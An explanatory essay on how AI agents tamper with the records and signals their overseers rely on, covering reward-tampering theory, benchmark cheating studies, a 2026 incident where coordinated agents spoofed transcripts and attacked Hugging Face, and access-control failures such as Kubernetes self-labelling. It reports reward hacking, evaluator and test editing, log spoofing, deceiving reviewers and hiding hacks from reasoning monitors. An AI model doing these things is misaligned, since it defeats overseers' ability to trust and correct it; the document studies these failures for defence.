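Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study the question with idealised learners that have unlimited computing power. At each step the agent can write a program for their delusion box, which uses it to turn the world's real output into what the agent observes. Four kinds of agent have access to it:

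| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward signal in its observations | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal seeker | Reaching a goal defined by its observations, the sooner the better | Produces the observations that satisfy the goal |
| Prediction seeker | Correct predictions of its next observation | Produces a predictable sequence |
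| Knowledge seeker | What it learns about its environment | Avoids using it consistently |

Ring and Orseau work out when the reinforcement learner will start. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and *r̄* the average reward it expects without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth more than *P*, because it pays 1 whenever the box exists. Not using it is worth less than *Pr̄* + (1 − *P*), even on the generous assumption that a world without a box always pays 1. The agent therefore uses the box, at the latest, when

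*P* > 1 / (2 − *r̄*)

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will use the box once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. One that expects 0.9 may wait until it is about 91% sure. As in the inequality, an agent that does well honestly has less to gain by tampering.

The goal seeker can need far less certainty that tampering will work. Each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal, so if the real goal takes ten steps and a fake one takes three, the agent gains by pursuing the fake one whenever its chance of working exceeds 2⁻⁷, which is less than 1%.

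To use the box, the goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace their observations of the world, which blinds them. The reinforcement learner's observation has two parts, a reward and everything else, and it can fake the reward while leaving the rest alone. Sharing a channel with the overseer therefore protects the overseer only if the agent cannot separate the part that is judged from the part it needs. Outside such models, the agent and overseer often don't share a channel. The deletion agent can inspect the database directly, while the permission program reads only the label, so the agent can write a false label and still know what the database contains.

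The agents in this basic set-up have nothing to lose, but Ring and Orseau also consider environments that can rewrite an agent's code. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement is a trivial program that sets the reward to zero. The optimal reinforcement learner then behaves exactly like an agent whose sole aim is to preserve its own code, because it already gets the maximum reward from the box and can lose it only by being replaced. A penalty for tampering might similarly lead a capable agent to keep tampering and focus on avoiding the penalty. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, not full proofs, and they expect learning agents to match the optimal ones only in the long run.

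### An agent that seeks the true reward

If the trouble is that agents maximise the reward they observe, one might build an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence and tries to earn the true reward. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, show that this is not enough. In their model each state *s* has a true reward *Ṙ*(*s*) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function *C*ₛ turns it into the observed reward:

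*R̂*(*s*) = *C*ₛ(*Ṙ*(*s*))

Tampering can corrupt an agent's reward signal, but so can a bug or a faulty sensor. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. Failure is measured by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than the best agent that knew the environment from the start.

If the true reward and the corruption could be anything, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each world with another in which the true reward of every state is 1 − *Ṙ*(*s*) and the corruption differs so that the observed rewards are the same. An agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it acts identically in both, and the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. The robot could leave the shower and bake cakes instead, but as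 far as it can observe, the reward for cakes may be the false one.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues then make the problem much easier. They limit how many states can be corrupt, let the agent reach any state and stay there, and assume that high true rewards are common. Even so, they construct environments in which the average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of states that might be corrupt. With a hundred such states, that is 0.99, close to the maximum of 1. The agent that seeks the true reward does as badly as the ordinary one. After exploring, it settles on the state that looks best given its beliefs, but another world would have produced the same observations even though that state has the lowest true reward there and a different state has the highest.

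These are worst-case results, so they do not imply that most environments are this difficult. They do limit how much it helps to make an agent's objective independent of the overseer's judgement. An agent that seeks the true reward has no reason to forge a score, but if a faulty score is its only evidence, it may still pursue a wrongly high score in the mistaken belief that it is accurate. It needs information from a source that the fault does not affect.

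### Telling the message from what it means

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach a stronger conclusion about agents that learn their goal from rewards. Suppose people send a large reward whenever something about the world satisfies them. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this, because the reward arrived every time they were satisfied. In the deletion case, points might come from removing databases nobody needs, or from records with the right three values. Both hypotheses fit the training data perfectly if the records have always been accurate. An agent could test them by relabelling one database and seeing whether it gets the point.

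If the point arrives, the hypothesis about records has passed a test that the other has failed, and the agent then has reason to control the records. Cohen's essay sets out six assumptions behind the argument and where each might fail. They support different premises of the incentive argument:

| Assumption | Premise it supports | Where it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as people do | It can find the step | Cohen sees little room for failure |
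| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them | It can find the step | Agents whose training keeps them close to human behaviour |
| It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that the signal itself is the goal | The judgement affects what it optimises | An agent that has only ever seen chess boards |
| It can test the two hypotheses cheaply | Tampering costs less than it yields | Agents that plan only over short periods |
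| If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | It can affect the input | An agent sealed in a room with its operator for each episode |
| An advanced agent can beat a weaker opponent in any game it is possible to win | Tampering costs less than it yields | Agents no more capable than the people guarding the reward |

Cohen thinks that most very advanced agents with long-term plans would meet all six. His deliberately optimistic guess is a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent built by people who ignore the problem would fail to meet at least one. These are personal estimates, and the argument is about agents capable enough to overcome human resistance. Tampering with an ordinary record requires much less capability. The deletion agent need not outwit anyone if its account can already edit the label, and it can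 test its hypothesis on a database that no one is watching.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

By definition, the agents in these models maximise reward, or at least try to. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, warn against reading too much into results about ideal reasoners when practical agents are neural networks, though they expect agents to come closer to the ideal as they become more intelligent. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner makes the more basic objection that training with reward does not generally produce an agent whose goal is reward.

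Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward. The essay is about methods that adjust a network directly towards actions that earned high reward, with no separate model of the world. In these methods, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot was attending to rubbish when it earned rewards for tidying, training strengthens its tendency to notice and pick up rubbish. The robot may later work out that a button delivers the reward, but nothing in its history gives it a reason to press the button. It might even avoid the button if it foresees that pressing it would change the robot so that it no longer tidies.

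Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training episode is also the only red object, for example, training favours agents that seek red objects too. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce people who care mainly about it.

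This argument challenges the premise that the judgement affects what the agent optimises. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, disputed the argument in the comments under the essay. He thinks an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world will score higher by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task, so training will tend to favour seeking reward over time. An agent could avoid this if reward matched task completion perfectly throughout training, but Christiano calls that an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden adds that small mismatches matter, because if human raters score the answers, an agent can nearly always do slightly better by predicting what they will like, and training keeps pushing it in that direction. Steven Byrnes thinks an agent may come to want to complete the task, to get the reward, or both, depending on details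 of the training.

Cohen gives an example where pursuing reward seems unavoidable. Suppose an agent has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, with fifty attempts at each. To do well, it must use its early attempts to learn what produces reward and then pursue that. Cohen expects an agent that has learned this strategy to consider it elsewhere too.

Turner's argument seems right as a criticism of the claim that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers by definition, but it is weaker as a forecast. Turner concedes that training on a broad range of tasks might reinforce thinking about reward, because reward is what the tasks have in common, and that the essay does not analyse systems that start from a pretrained language model. This omission matters for current agents because a language model has usually been trained on a lot of text about rewards, tests and graders before reinforcement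 learning begins. The thoughts that Turner expects to be missing early in training may therefore already be there for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

The objection also matters less for approvals than for rewards. An agent that cares only about clearing its list of databases does not value approval for its own sake, but it needs approval to finish, and it can get that approval with a false label. Even an agent with no interest in reward could have a reason to interfere with the reward process. Quintin Pope remarks in a note to Turner's essay that an AI would probably want control of the reward button, if only to prevent training from changing its values in ways it would not endorse.

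## Tampering observed in trained AI systems

Incentive arguments establish when tampering would benefit an agent, but not how often trained systems tamper or why. An agent may alter a record deliberately, expecting the change to mislead an overseer, or it may do so out of habit, without considering the overseer, because training rewarded similar edits. Training can also make a record less reliable without the agent editing it, for example by teaching a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. The record may look the same in each case, so evidence about motive has to come from other sources, such as what the agent wrote before it acted.

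In an early demonstration with language models, Denison and colleagues (2024, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*) trained models on a sequence of increasingly exploitable tasks. The trained models sometimes went on to alter the code that defined their own reward. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026, *Alignment Tampering*) point out that the altered files were not used in the models' actual training, so the edits brought the models no reward. The experiment is therefore mainly evidence that models trained to exploit easy tasks may carry that habit over to their reward function.

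Evaluators have since seen similar behaviour in models that nobody had trained to show it. *Background*, an overview from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US standards agency NIST, cites a 2025 report by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR saw models try, often successfully, to raise their scores by changing tests or scoring code, finding the answers, or using other loopholes. The overview also cites researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic who built impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated on most of them, and more capable models generally cheated more.

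### Editing the evaluator

Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, measured how often agents change the code that scores them. Each agent had to improve a small machine-learning system at one of three tasks: predicting credit risk, recognising objects in photographs, or judging whether text is positive or negative. In every run the agent got a fresh folder with a training script, an evaluation script and the data. It proposed edits to the files, and a program applied them, trained the system and ran the evaluation. The evaluation script was among the files the agent could edit, so it could raise its score by rewriting that script instead of improving the system.

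To tell these apart, the benchmark compares the evaluation script's reported score with a trusted reference metric. When the evaluator is locked, the reference comes from a clean copy of the scoring code outside the folder. A verdict of tampering requires both a mismatch between the two scores and evidence that the agent changed the evaluator. The evidence matters because the scores also disagreed in control runs where the agent made no edits, in 7 of 120 runs with one model and 4 of 120 with the other.

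Atinafu and Cohen ran scripted attacks to find out what was possible, and ordinary agents to find out what models tend to do. They prompted the ordinary agents to improve the metric, without suggesting tampering. The scripted attacks also covered a second kind of cheating, in which the training script reads test data it should never access.

| Protection | Scripted tampering with the evaluator succeeds | Scripted reading of test data succeeds | Ordinary agents' runs compromised |
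|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Test data blocked during training | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary agents tried to tamper with the evaluator in half of their runs and never tried to read the test data. Locking the evaluator eliminated successful tampering. This largely follows from the setup, because under a lock the reported score is the trusted score, whatever the agent does to its own copy of the script. The paper's abstract says the lock eliminated the attempts themselves, but the results show only that they stopped working.

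Locking the evaluator increased the median running time of ordinary agents by roughly 25 to 31%, partly because of the extra checks. In the control runs, where the agent changed nothing, locking the evaluator and blocking the test data together added only about 2%.

The 50% figure is weak evidence about current agents. It comes from TinyLlama (about 1 billion parameters) and Qwen1.5-7B (about 7 billion), both small and dated by 2026. The figure also combines two agent designs, each used in half the runs. Both models had a rate of exactly one half, which would happen if one design always edited the evaluator and the other never did. In that case, the result would mostly reflect how the researchers set up their agents.

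The study shows even less about motive. It counts any proposed edit to the main evaluation script as an attempt, and a weak model told to improve a number might edit that script without understanding its purpose. The edits clearly inflated the recorded scores in compromised runs, but the study did not examine what the agents were trying to achieve. Its results would look the same if the agents had no idea they were deceiving anyone.

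### What government evaluators found

CAISI searched its old evaluation logs for cheating with a tool built on a language model, and people then checked each successful case. Hamin and Edelman, who reported the results in late 2025, define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it. They give these lower bounds for the share of logs in which a model succeeded by cheating:

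| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | How models cheated | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solve hacking puzzles | Found the answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix past bugs in real software | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix past bugs in real software | Disabled checks so that the tests passed | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Exploit a known vulnerability | Crashed the server by other means | 4.8% |

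Most of this behavior is not tampering. A model that finds an answer online does not alter the scoring or its inputs. A model that crashes a server by flooding it with data games the score, because the scoring system correctly records that the server went down. Disabling a check is harder to classify, but it seems closer to gaming, because the check was part of the software the model had to repair and the tests ran unaltered.

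In the clearest tampering in CAISI's logs, five models edited the test files on at least one of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks. OpenAI's o4-mini did so most often. Some edits changed the expected results and others skipped failing tests. According to CAISI, none worked, because the scoring system restores the original tests before grading. CAISI adds that models tried to solve tasks in unintended ways much more often than they succeeded. If the evaluator is well protected, the count of successful cheating can therefore be low even when models often try.

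CAISI chose not to investigate whether a model understood that it was breaking the rules, reasoning that a benchmark measures the wrong thing whenever a solution departs from the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended. This matches the definition of tampering used for overseers in general, but it means that readers cannot tell from the logs whether an edit was deliberate or habitual.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined the motives for cheating in general in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. It used a monitor to check the full record of each attempt at its hacking tasks and flag actions outside the rules. Every model tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that AISI tested five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%. Unlike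 the study with impossible benchmarks, AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more. It suggests that the details of a model's training matter more than its ability.

When AISI later asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited, the models did not reliably admit it, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some acknowledged the action but said the rules allowed it, which may have been a sincere misunderstanding. Models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, which could reflect habit or a choice that the reasoning did not record. In some cases, though, a model considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway, which is good evidence of a deliberate choice.

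### The Hugging Face incident

The most detailed evidence of tampering outside a designed experiment comes from an incident in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret string as proof. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

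OpenAI invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the records, and they worked at the company for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) focuses on July 7 to July 13. It draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released.

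Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete as intended. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the specified vulnerability. Within hours of starting to exchange messages, the agents worked out how to produce correct flags without breaking into anything. They did not simply submit these flags, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained them.

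The agents were wrong about this check. METR understands that OpenAI never implemented it, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. Instead, they spent days on joint projects to deceive a scorer that did not exist. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face as part of the same effort, hoping to find out how the scoring worked.

Altering a transcript could not have raised the chance of approval, so in the earlier inequality *p*₁ equaled *p*₀ and tampering had no real benefit. But the agents acted on their own estimates of *p*₀ and *p*₁. An overseer who has removed the gain from tampering may therefore still see attempts if the agents don't know the gain is gone. Telling agents about a check can also give them a reason to tamper with the information it uses, even if nobody ever runs the check.

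### What the agents did to their transcripts

METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to search all the transcripts for signs of tampering. At least 20% of the agents expressed clear interest in altering their transcripts. METR thinks this is an underestimate because the search applied a narrow standard. Earlier, looser searches, which also counted some other ways of interfering with the scorer, gave figures of around 50%.

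Far fewer agents succeeded. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained spoofed tool calls, in which the transcript shows a different command or result from the real one. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears with the output "SPOOFTEST". All the spoofing METR saw was small, obvious trials like this. Agents discussed using spoofing to stage a false but legitimate-looking solution, but METR found no transcript in which an agent had spoofed many calls to do so.

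Spoofing could only falsify new entries. METR also found frequent attempts to edit or delete earlier ones, but no successful change. Many agents had already seen the flag for their task and expected the scorer to disqualify them if it noticed. Some edited log files that they could reach, though they usually recognised that a scorer would probably rely on something else. OpenAI recorded the real transcripts by a separate mechanism, so these edits did not affect them. The result supports keeping logs where agents cannot write to them and making any alteration detectable.

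The percentages describe a selected group of agents, so 7% is not an estimate of how often such models falsify their records in ordinary use. Nearly all the transcripts came from agents that had used the message board, where methods of tampering circulated freely. METR did not study the many thousands of other agents that OpenAI launched. An agent working alone on a task it could complete would have had less reason to tamper and less help doing it.

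### Motive in the incident

METR's observations are the strongest evidence so far that agents tamper deliberately. The agents wrote down their aims, chose methods to suit them and tested whether the methods worked. One considered writing a log with a "sanitized fake trajectory", hoping the scorer would prefer it to the real one. In every case METR saw, the stated aim of altering a transcript was to deceive the automated scorer, not a person.

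Agents sometimes misled people about other things. One submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described it as temporary diagnostics. A reviewer would have relied on that description, so it was also a false oversight input. METR found few cases of agents reasoning about how to avoid detection by people, and most of those were weak. But it also found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person to what was happening, and no agent actually alerted anyone.

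Some agents risked or sacrificed their own success to run experiments. Experiments with the tool-call system could disable an agent's own run, and METR describes several that probably did. In other experiments, agents gave up their remaining chance of completing a task so that other agents could learn something about the scorer. These experiments make little sense under the inequality for when tampering is worthwhile, which compares an agent's gain with its own loss. They are easier to explain if the agents also gave weight to the group's success, as many of them wrote in their reasoning.

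The behaviour could still be partly habit. METR did not investigate how training produced it. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they took up requests from strangers so readily. An agent can also form a deliberate plan because past training rewarded similar plans. Only experiments on training could show where such a plan came from, since transcripts give evidence only about the plan itself.

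One detail suggests that habit played a part. The agents took great care with the actions in their transcripts but barely tried to disguise their written reasoning, although a scorer with the whole transcript could have read that too. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that because OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning, the agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading it. If so, the agents' idea of what an overseer looks at came partly from their training and was incomplete.

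### How far METR's findings can be trusted

METR had unusually good access, but its evidence has several weaknesses, most of which it acknowledges. The main one is that it searched for tampering in records that the agents had been trying to tamper with. Subtle spoofing would be harder to find than obvious trials, and METR cannot rule out that it missed some. METR argues that the trials it saw are far from tampering that leaves no trace, and that it would have expected to see something in between. This argument is reasonable, but it is weaker than a check against a record that the agents could not have affected.

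The data were also incomplete. METR tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors. It found the exact action behind 93 and the likely author of six more, and concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. Most transcripts were missing small parts. The investigation stopped at July 13, and OpenAI reports that agents broke into more of its systems over the following days. METR therefore cannot say whether any of those agents changed older entries.

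The investigators could not read everything, because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that they sometimes took a while to notice. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Its summary of the malicious change to the Hugging Face repository, for instance, did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. METR therefore warns that its account may be too charitable to the agents, or may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated they were.

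GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the incident. METR noticed no deception by the model doing the analysis, but acknowledges that its methods would not reliably have revealed it. The arrangement repeats the problem of an overseer who reads only a summary, and here the model that wrote the summary had the same training as some of the agents under investigation.

OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published account. METR says the removals were not important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. METR accepted no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and says it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future.

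### Influencing the preference data

A model can also affect how overseers judge it without editing any record. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train language models, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and people or another model choose the better ones. These choices train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer and supplies the reward in later training. If *y*₁ is the preferred answer to a prompt *x* and *y*₀ the rejected one, the reward model *r* learns by making the average of

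−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₀))

as small as possible. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the expression shrinks as the reward model scores the preferred answer further above the rejected one. The data show which answer won but not why. If good answers usually share some irrelevant feature, the reward model may learn to reward the feature as well.

To exploit this, Hahm and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, to answer prompts containing the words "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned AI or a poor answer that didn't. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the researchers paired the best answer with the worst. In 41.2% of the pairs, only the better answer mentioned AI, while in 0.1% only the worse one did. A survey of human raters gave similar figures, 36.1% and 1.3%.

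Training on these preferences raised the share of answers mentioning AI from 19% to nearly 100%. The increase came from the link between the keyword and answer quality, not from a preference for the keyword itself. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the keyword 79.4% of the time. Hahm and colleagues confirmed the link's role by varying it in a test that used the reward model to pick the best of several answers instead of training on its scores. When the difference in quality was slight, the share of chosen answers with the keyword rose from 11.0% to 33.2% as the number of candidates went from 1 to 16. The share did not rise when there was no real difference in quality.

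The same method amplified nine other tendencies, including promoting particular brands, spreading political propaganda and expressing self-preservation. The preference data could also spread the keyword to models that had no such link. When Hahm and colleagues trained a clean version of Qwen3-4B using the affected data, its use of the keyword rose from 10.0% to 21.4%, and a small Llama model's use rose from 11.0% to 15.0%. Existing methods for making reward models more robust limited the effect, but they also made the answers somewhat worse.

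This case fits the definition of tampering less well than a forged log does, although Hahm and colleagues call it alignment tampering. The preference labels were correct, because the chosen answers were better. The mistake was assuming that preferring an answer means approving of everything in it. The case resembles an accurate but selective report, which is tampering only if the overseer takes it to mean more than it does.

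The researchers created the link between keyword and quality themselves, so the experiment cannot show anything about the model's motive. The mechanism can work without the model knowing that it is being trained or wanting a particular result. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training strongly enough to matter, but they show that the overseer could not infer intent from the preference data alone. A model that deliberately wrote badly whenever it left out a favourite message would produce the same pattern of choices as one that had picked up the link by accident.

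### When training degrades the record

An agent's written reasoning can become misleading without the agent forging it. Training that acts directly on this reasoning can teach a model to stop mentioning its reward hacks, which are solutions that earn a high score without doing the task properly, whether or not it stops using them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example, in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. To estimate the effects of such training, Google analysed an existing small training run and looked for reward hacks.

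During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

A monitor that looked for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the model's conduct got worse. Suppose the model began with 100 hacks, about 11 of them silent, meaning that a reader of the reasoning could not see them. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the features associated with hacking, the model would finish with 126 hacks, and the number of silent ones would have roughly quadrupled to about 46. This is only an illustration, since features associated with hacking are not the same as hacks.

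Google compared the run with a similar one in which it had hidden the model's reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. However, the evidence comes from only one small run that was not part of any production model, and the comparison was not a controlled experiment.

The result does not show that the model decided to hide anything. Reinforcement learning makes penalised text less likely, so a model can stop writing about shortcuts without planning to deceive its readers. In the notation used for tampering, training changed θ, the relation between the facts and the record, and the developers chose that training. Records can also degrade without training, as when a claim loses its verification label while one model passes it to another. Even without a plan to deceive, a model that has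 learned not to mention shortcuts might keep omitting them in later work, and an overseer could easily mistake that silence for good conduct.

Google's result also affects how much overseers could rely on evidence like that from the Hugging Face incident in future cases. METR could identify the agents' aims because the agents wrote about them freely, and it thinks they may have done so because OpenAI tries not to train on written reasoning. If OpenAI's training had penalised talk of cheating, the same searches might have found far fewer than 20% of agents interested in altering their transcripts, even if the agents had behaved the same way.

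## Access rules that depend on attributes, and how they fail

An access rule is about the simplest overseer an agent can have. It compares a few named values with a written condition. Researchers can therefore prove which changes to the values will change the decision, which nobody can yet do when the overseer is a language model that reads transcripts.

### The path of a request

*Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) defines ABAC more fully. Under its definition, a request is allowed or denied according to policies about the subject's attributes, the object's attributes, and environment conditions. The subject is the person or program making the request, and the object is what the request is about. In the deletion case, the agent is the subject and the database is the object. An environment condition is a circumstance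 that belongs to neither, such as the time of day. The label `environment = test` is therefore an attribute of the object, despite its name.

Older methods are roughly special cases of ABAC. An access control list is a rule about one attribute, the requester's identity, and role-based systems use a rule about the requester's job. ABAC can combine many attributes, so nobody has to list in advance who may do what. For example, a hospital can let all nurse practitioners in cardiology view heart patients' records, and a newly hired one gets access as soon as someone records their job and department. Administrators can also change who has access by changing attribute values, but so can anyone else who is able to change those values.

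Four components handle a request. In the deletion case they would work like this:

1. The agent sends a command to delete a database. A *policy enforcement point* intercepts the command before it reaches the database.
2. The enforcement point asks a *policy decision point* whether to let the command through.
3. The decision point needs the three values in the rule. *Policy information points* supply them, in this case the label store, the backup program's status record and the ticket system.
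4. The decision point compares the values with the rule and returns "permit" or "deny".
5. The enforcement point passes the command on or refuses it.

Administrators write, test and store the rule beforehand through a *policy administration point*. In a small company one program may do all of these jobs, but each can still fail separately. The enforcement point can't protect the database if the agent has another route to it, as the PocketOS agent did. Engineers therefore want a reference monitor, an enforcement mechanism that no request can bypass.

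ABAC also requires the company to trust more parties than an access control list does. Instead of mainly trusting the object's owner, who decides which names go on the list, the company has to trust the people who write the policies and everyone who issues an attribute. For the deletion rule, the attributes come from the backup program, the ticket system and whoever sets labels.

### A correct rule with a false value

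The deletion rule checks only recorded values, so testing it cannot show whether its decisions are safe. An engineer could try all eight true/false combinations of its three conditions and find no fault, and the rule would still allow the deletion of a live database that someone has labelled "test".

Hu and colleagues' 2019 guide therefore concentrates on the attributes. It identifies five areas that affect how much confidence a system can place in them:

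| Area | What it covers | How it could fail in the deletion case |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Planning which attributes exist, who is responsible for them and which values they can take | Nobody has decided who may label a database |
| Veracity | Whether values are correct and come from trustworthy sources | The label reads "test", but the database holds customer records |
| Security | Protecting values in storage and on their way to the decision point | The agent edits the backup field |
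| Readiness | Keeping values current and available | The decision point uses yesterday's copy of the label |
| Management | Maintaining attributes, including information about their origin and logs of changes | Nobody can find out who changed the label |

The guide's discussion of veracity distinguishes the authority of a source from the truth of what it supplies. A lender may be sure that a credit score came from a particular agency and still disagree with the score. Cryptography helps mainly with authority. A system can compute a digital fingerprint of each attribute and sign the collection, so that any later alteration can be detected. As with sealed logs, however, the signed value may have been wrong from the start.

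A system can also store information about an attribute alongside its value. In the guide's example, a person's record includes its confidence level (self-reported), the website that supplied it and the date it was last updated. That confidence level may be enough for a request for public information but not for access to a sensitive system. The deletion rule could similarly require a label with high confidence. But the decision would then also depend on the confidence level, so the company would have to stop the agent from changing that too.

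### Machines that labelled themselves

Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running programs across many machines, had to solve this problem. Each machine, called a node, runs a program called the kubelet, which registers the node with a central server and reports labels describing it. A scheduler decides which node runs each program, and administrators can restrict a program to nodes with a certain label.

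Kubelets originally had full control over their own nodes' labels, according to *Bounding Self-Labeling Kubelets*, the Kubernetes proposal that changed this. The original arrangement let new machines join without anyone entering their details centrally, but it also let an intruder who controlled one ordinary node attract programs meant for other nodes.

In the proposal's example, regulations require a company to use dedicated machines for an application that handles personal information. The company labels these machines `foo/dedicated=customer-info-app` and configures the scheduler to run the application only on machines with that label. If an intruder registers a compromised machine with the same label, the scheduler may send the application and the personal information there. An intruder can use the same method to get a public web server's secret key, because Kubernetes gives the key to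 the machine that runs the server.

The label was supposed to show that an administrator had chosen the machine for sensitive work, but a machine could set the label itself. The intruder therefore does not have to break into the dedicated machines or find a bug in the scheduler, which follows its rule correctly.

The developers addressed this by reserving some label names for administrators. The central server now rejects any attempt by a kubelet to add, change or remove a label that begins with the prefix `node-restriction.kubernetes.io/`. Under the project's other official prefixes, kubelets may set only approved labels, such as those for the node's name, operating system and location.

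Kubelets can still set labels with a company's own prefix, because the developers did not want to break existing uses. The label in the example, `foo/dedicated`, is therefore as easy to fake as before. The fix reserves a prefix for labels that kubelets must not set, but administrators have to move important labels to it themselves. Kubernetes has protected this prefix since version 1.13, but it delayed some restrictions on other official labels until version 1.19, when it no longer supported the older kubelets that relied on those labels.

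The developers considered letting administrators edit the list of allowed labels through the central server's programming interface. They preferred a fixed list because it is simpler to reason about and works the same way everywhere. They also saw that a compromised node might escalate its privileges by finding a way to add a label to an editable list and then assigning itself that label. Building the list into the software removes this path, although someone still has to control changes to the software.

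Other designs had different problems. A configuration file would be hard to inspect and to keep consistent across several copies of the server. Allowing only approved labels would disrupt too many existing systems. The developers also considered accepting any label but closing the node to new work if it used a forbidden one. This would probably have required another program to inspect the labels and reopen the node, which they thought too complex.

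According to current Kubernetes documentation, nodes are also barred from declaring their own role, so an ordinary node cannot claim to be part of the system that controls the others. But nodes can still report their own region, so a company that uses the region label to keep data inside a country is relying on each node to report its true location.

A later flaw showed how hard it is to block every way a node can change its own labels. Kubernetes' *[Security Advisory] CVE-2025-5187* explains that nodes could create and modify their own records but not delete them. A compromised node could modify its record to name an owner that did not exist. An automatic clean-up process would then delete the record, and the node could register again with different labels or taints, which are marks that keep work away from a node. No single permission was obviously dangerous, but combined with the clean-up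 process they let a node get its own record deleted. OSV's *CVE-2025-5187* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the severity as medium, at 6.7 out of 10. The developers fixed the flaw by stopping nodes from changing the ownership field.

### Leaving an attribute out

A requester who cannot forge an attribute may still be able to hide one. Crampton and Morisset (2011), in *PTaCL*, call this an attribute hiding attack and believe they were the first to identify it. Their example is a company, A, whose employees may read its confidential documents unless they also work for its direct competitor, B. The rule should treat requests as follows:

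| Attributes in the request | Correct decision |
|---|---|
| employer = A, confidential = true | Allow |
| employer = A, employer = B, confidential = true | Deny |
| confidential = false | Allow |
| confidential = true, with no employer given | Do not allow |

Someone who works for both companies should get the decision in the second row. If that person leaves out `employer = B`, the request becomes identical to the first row's and the system allows it. Every value in the request is true, so checking the values for accuracy would not reveal the omission.

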